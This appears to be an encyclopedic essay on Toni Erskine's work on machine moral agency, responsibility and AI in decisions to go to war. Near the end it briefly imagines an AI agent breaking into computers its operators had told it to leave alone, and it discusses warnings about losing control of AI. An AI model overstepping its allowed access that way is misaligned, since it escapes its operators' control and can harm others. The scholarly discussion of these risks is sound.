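The November 2023 issue, listed in another post titled *New Issue* (2023), included a symposium on "Global IR", a movement to bring histories and ideas from outside the West into a field that developed largely in Britain and the United States. Michael Barnett and Ayşe Zarakol warned of an "essentialism trap", the danger of treating a culture or region as if it had one fixed character. Zarakol also wrote an article with Tarak Barkawi and Christopher Murray on power, knowledge and empire in the same debate. Two other articles questioned whether "middle power", a label that Australian governments often apply to their own country, is a useful category.

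Erskine and Guzzini left the editorship in 2023, and Welch stayed. By 2024, International Theory listed Claudia Aradau and Catherine Lu, who contributed to the tragedy book, as his fellow editors. Welch and Lu now edit the journal with Mark Raymond and Maja Zehfuss. Since leaving, Erskine has co-edited special issues on artificial intelligence and war, a subject to which she is also one of the main contributors.

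## From institutions to artificial intelligence and war

Erskine's interest in artificial intelligence (AI) began well before she left *International Theory*. She explained how it came about in *'New Technologies'*, an interview with her ANU colleague Sarah Logan that ANU's records date to 2018 or 2019. According to the abstract, she moved from the ethics of war to the moral agency of institutions, and then to AI. She therefore already had a theory about one kind of non-human agent, institutions, when she turned to machines.

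The dates support her account of how her career developed. In September 2017, before she joined ANU, Erskine presented an early version of her argument about machines at a workshop in Cambridge. The participants included Onora O'Neill, whose comparison of institutions and individuals Erskine had long drawn on, and Philip Pettit and Christian List, two leading theorists of group agency.

### Posts and projects

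At that time Erskine was still at UNSW Canberra. Her role at its cyber security centre brought her close to military technology, though her biographies do not say that it led her to AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where she is an associate fellow, hosted the Cambridge workshop, so her connection with the centre predates its 2018 agreement with the Coral Bell School.

At the Australian National University (ANU), Erskine joined a larger project led by the philosopher Seth Lazar. The university's *Humanising Machine Intelligence project launches at ANU* describes a team of philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists, with more than A$1.5 million a year from the university for at least three years. The team aimed to design AI that reflected "Australian values". Lazar added that Australians disagree about values and that the choice of which to build in should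 be democratically legitimate. The Conversation lists Erskine as a chief investigator, and IPAA ACT calls her a founding member.

From 2021 to 2023 Erskine was academic lead of AI for Social Good, a project of the UN Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific and the Association of Pacific Rim Universities. The project was about how governments in the region could use and regulate AI. According to the Australian National University, she worked closely with government departments in Thailand and Bangladesh.

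The universities' association and Google's charitable arm also funded the first stage of her research on machines as moral agents. Erskine and Miller (2026) still criticise Google in *Computer says, "war"* for dropping its promise not to build AI for weapons.

### What a machine would need

Erskine set out her full argument about machines in the *Review of International Studies* in 2024. She argues that being human is not enough to make someone a moral agent, since small children are human but are not moral agents. Being human is also unnecessary if organisations can be moral agents, as she had argued since 2001. In that case, a lack of consciousness or emotions does not by itself rule out a machine, since states lack them too. The question is which capacities a moral agent needs and whether a machine has them.

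Erskine does not set a very high standard for moral agency. O'Neill had pointed out that people are the usual model of a moral agent even though their reasoning, knowledge and independence are limited. A machine would not have to deliberate or reflect perfectly either.

The main doubt about a group is whether it is a single agent or just a collection of people, while the doubt about a machine is whether its actions are its own. The Phalanx, a naval defence system, can find, track and fire on a target without human intervention, but it cannot question the aims its designers gave it. Erskine thinks a moral agent needs "reflexive" autonomy, which would require a machine to be able to evaluate and revise the code it runs on, act on its own reasons, and choose to do otherwise.

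She calls a machine that would meet this standard a "synthetic moral agent" and holds that none yet exists. The 2024 article takes no position on whether one ever could, but the Australian Institute of International Affairs notes that she is sceptical.

Erskine's requirement about code looks stricter than anything she asks of people. People can't rewrite their own brains, but they can come to reject beliefs they grew up with. If that is enough for a person, a machine that could reject a goal after reflection should also qualify, even if it couldn't edit its own software. This test is fairer but harder to apply, because a machine might produce a statement rejecting a goal without having reflected.

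Erskine also describes the actions of present systems as "precisely programmed", which suits the Phalanx better than newer AI. A machine-learning system derives its rules from data instead of following rules written by engineers, and Erskine herself stresses that the results are opaque and often unpredictable. She therefore cannot explain everything such a system does by pointing to a programmer's plan. This does not make the system a moral agent, because unpredictable behaviour need not be chosen.

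She also warns against assuming that a synthetic moral agent would behave well. It would probably feel no pain, have no sympathy for an enemy and not care what others thought of it. Restraint in war depends heavily on such feelings, as her first book shows with the example of a soldier who hesitates to shoot. Armies also spare prisoners partly in the hope that the other side will do the same, and a machine that could not suffer would gain nothing from this arrangement. Even if it were free of the hatred that leads to atrocities, it might have little reason to follow the rules.

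Erskine thinks that plans for weapons that are both fully autonomous and reliably ethical are close to incoherent, because a machine that could really choose could choose to break the laws of war.

### Misplaced responsibility

Erskine's more immediate concern is what she calls misplaced responsibility, which means assigning duties or blame to something that cannot bear them. She had made a similar complaint about politicians who blame "the international community". AI makes the mistake more tempting because a machine can appear to make decisions.

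One of Erskine's examples is a robot built like a stick insect, about as long as a small adult, that cleared mines by stepping on them. In a demonstration for the military, it lost one leg after another until it was dragging itself along on the last. The engineer was delighted, but the colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane. She reasons that if an experienced officer could see suffering in such a simple machine, people could just as easily see judgement in a more sophisticated one.

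People also tend to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it, a habit known as automation bias. Mary Cummings, who studies how people work with automated systems, warned that it can create a "moral buffer" between people and their actions. Erskine applies this to the Super aEgis II, a South Korean robotic sentry gun tested in the demilitarised zone with North Korea. The gun can identify and track a target by itself, but a human operator must enter a password and then give the command to fire. This is a weak safeguard if the operator approves whatever target the gun selects.

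The gun broadcasts a warning before it fires: "Turn back, or we'll shoot!" Erskine likes the "we", whether or not the designers meant anything by it, because it reminds the operator that she is taking part in the decision.

In Erskine's view, relying on AI does not reduce anyone's responsibility. She had already argued in her work on coalitions that acting with others does not lessen an agent's blame, and there is even less reason for AI to lessen it, since a machine is not a partner. She also claims that AI increases responsibility, because better tools allow a soldier or a state to foresee and do more.

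That is less convincing when the user cannot check what the tool produces. An officer may receive a recommendation based on far more data than she could read and have no way of telling whether it is wrong. Erskine's own rule is that responsibility depends on what an agent can do, so it would be unfair to blame the officer for an error she could not have found. Much of the blame would move to the institution that told her to rely on the system, which fits easily with Erskine's theory of institutions.

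### AI and the decision to go to war

Most debate about military AI is about weapons and the choice of targets. Erskine turned to the resort to force, which is a state's decision to start a war or military intervention. From 2022 to 2025 she led a project on this subject, *Anticipating the Future of War*, which Australia's Department of Defence funded. She also gave the 2023 John Gee Memorial Lecture, "Before Algorithmic Armageddon: The Immediate Risks of AI in War".

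The project examined what risks and opportunities AI would bring to decisions on the resort to force. According to the Australian National University's *AI, Automated Systems, and Future Use-of-Force Decision Making*, it was planned as two workshops and a policy roundtable over two years. The project took about two and a half years. Erskine ran the workshops, in June 2023 and July 2024, with Steven Miller, who directs Harvard's International Security Program. At the roundtable, officials from defence, foreign affairs, home affairs and industry commented on the researchers' draft recommendations.

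AI could affect the decision to go to war in two ways. A state might let a machine respond to an attack by itself, for example in cyberspace, where people may be too slow. Or its leaders might consult a decision-support system, software that gives predictions or recommendations to the people who make the final decision. It might estimate how likely a neighbour is to invade, or how many people would die in a war.

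Erskine and Miller edited two special issues from the project, one of thirteen articles in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* (2024) and one of fourteen in *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance* (2026). In *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, their introduction to the 2024 issue, they called it "inevitable" that AI would come to influence such decisions more directly. They reasoned that governments already use AI for many other decisions and will not want to fall behind their rivals.

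By 2026 Erskine and Miller had more evidence for their forecast. Contractors had reportedly tested systems for predicting attacks, including with US special forces, and in late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all agreed to supply AI models for American defence. Even so, Erskine and Miller accept that their forecast is still speculative, and "likely" would be a better word than "inevitable". Governments can refuse some uses of AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, although this would not stop AI from supplying the warnings a president acts on.

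Not all the contributors shared Erskine's worries. The philosopher Karina Vold thinks AI could help commanders by narrowing down their options and compensating for fatigue. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes suggest that it could help leaders in a nuclear crisis to see that an adversary is acting out of fear. Mitja Sienknecht, a political scientist, sees a "responsibility gap" where decisions cannot be traced to any one person, and proposes an oversight body whose members would help to close it. Erskine is more inclined to say that responsibility remains with the state and its leaders. The two views are compatible if Sienknecht's body is meant to ensure that somebody accepts responsibility.

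### Recommendations to governments

Erskine prepared the project's policy report, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, which contains recommendations from 22 researchers. The full version dates from August 2025. In addition to misplaced responsibility, her own brief warns of "predicted permissibility", in which a computer's output makes a difficult judgement look certain. For instance, if a system put the chance of an attack at 90 per cent, leaders might treat the number as enough to justify striking first, even though they would still have to ask whether the attack was imminent and whether they had any peaceful way to prevent it.

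Erskine recommends teaching political and military leaders that the outputs of AI systems used in decisions about going to war are "data-driven guesses". She also wants governments to state explicitly that leaders and the relevant executive and legislative bodies remain responsible for those decisions, whatever the software recommends. She says designers should avoid making the systems seem human.

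A further brief, written with the sociologist Jenny Davis, is closer to Erskine's older work. Erskine and Davis call the spread of AI through a government "Borgs in the org", after the part-machine villains of *Star Trek*, and argue that it could make a state worse at learning from its mistakes. Officials might be unable to reconstruct why the state acted as it did and might leave less time for checks, while systems trained on past data would favour repeating past patterns. They advise governments to re-establish lines of accountability that AI disrupts and to protect the time for review.

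In Erskine's theory, a state is a moral agent partly because it can reflect on its own conduct, so a state that relied too heavily on AI could become less of a moral agent. This argument is perhaps the most original part of the project. For now it is a prediction, and she and Davis do not show that this has happened anywhere.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. Erskine submitted an abridged version of the project's policy report, and the Secretary-General's report of June 2025 included a summary of its recommendations. Erskine had also spoken at an intergovernmental summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, on what Carnegie Council describes as a panel about the need for international governance.

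Erskine and Miller write that the project's articles "both prompted and foreshadowed" the UN's wider interest in military AI. The articles did foreshadow it, since the first special issue came out six months before the resolution, but it is harder to show that they prompted it. A summary in a report that collects submissions shows that the UN received the project's advice, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

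### Imitation and loss of control

In January 2026, Erskine and Miller wrote that current language models seem to deliberate, understand and reflect but "possess none of these capacities". They argued that the models only predict which symbol is likely to come next, so they "always make things up", even if the result sometimes happens to be true. They saw the main danger as leaders who mistake imitation for judgement and cede responsibility to AI, rather than AI escaping human control. The British International Studies Association (BISA, 2026) listed a conference panel that June as the final stage of the project, with much the same framing.

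The account of language models is hasty. No one can judge how well a system reasons just from knowing that it predicts symbols, because predicting well may require working through a problem. "Made up" is a poor description of a mathematical proof that a model writes and a computer confirms at every step. AI has also improved quickly since January 2026, so advice that depends on its being unreliable will become outdated.

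Erskine's advice about responsibility should last longer than her description of the machines, which becomes weaker as AI improves. A system that was almost always right would still not be answerable for a war, and leaders would be even more tempted to defer to it, making her worry about the people who use AI more pressing.

Erskine's theory of institutions creates a deeper difficulty. She says that a state, although it has no mind of its own, deliberates when it gathers information and reaches decisions through its procedures. If working procedures are enough for a state, she needs to explain why they could never be enough for a language model. She could answer that the people inside a state supply the understanding, but then non-human agents would depend on human minds. A better answer is that states have reflexive autonomy, meaning that they can revise their own purposes, and she can ask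 for evidence that a model does the same. In 2024 she treated this as largely an empirical question, which is more careful than the flat denial of January 2026.

On loss of control, Erskine and Miller argue against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Center for AI Safety, who have all warned that advanced AI could threaten human survival. They cite others who question such warnings, including the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who gave the keynote at the launch of Humanising Machine Intelligence.

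But Erskine can be right that no machine is a moral agent and still underestimate the danger of losing control of one. A system could do great harm by pursuing a goal that nobody intended, even if it didn't understand right and wrong. If an AI agent broke into computers that its operators had told it to leave alone, it would be out of their control in the ordinary sense, and the blame would still belong to the people and companies that built and released it.

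The two dangers can also occur together. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who contributed to both special issues, imagines uncrewed submarines starting a war, partly because one fails to recognize a warning shot. The governments in her scenario have ceded a decision to machines and lost control of events as a result.

Erskine and Miller doubt warnings of existential threats, but they make an exception for nuclear weapons. They accept that existing AI could contribute to a nuclear catastrophe even if a person always gives the final order. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike, and in a crisis he might have only minutes to decide whether to believe a warning that neither he nor his advisers could check.
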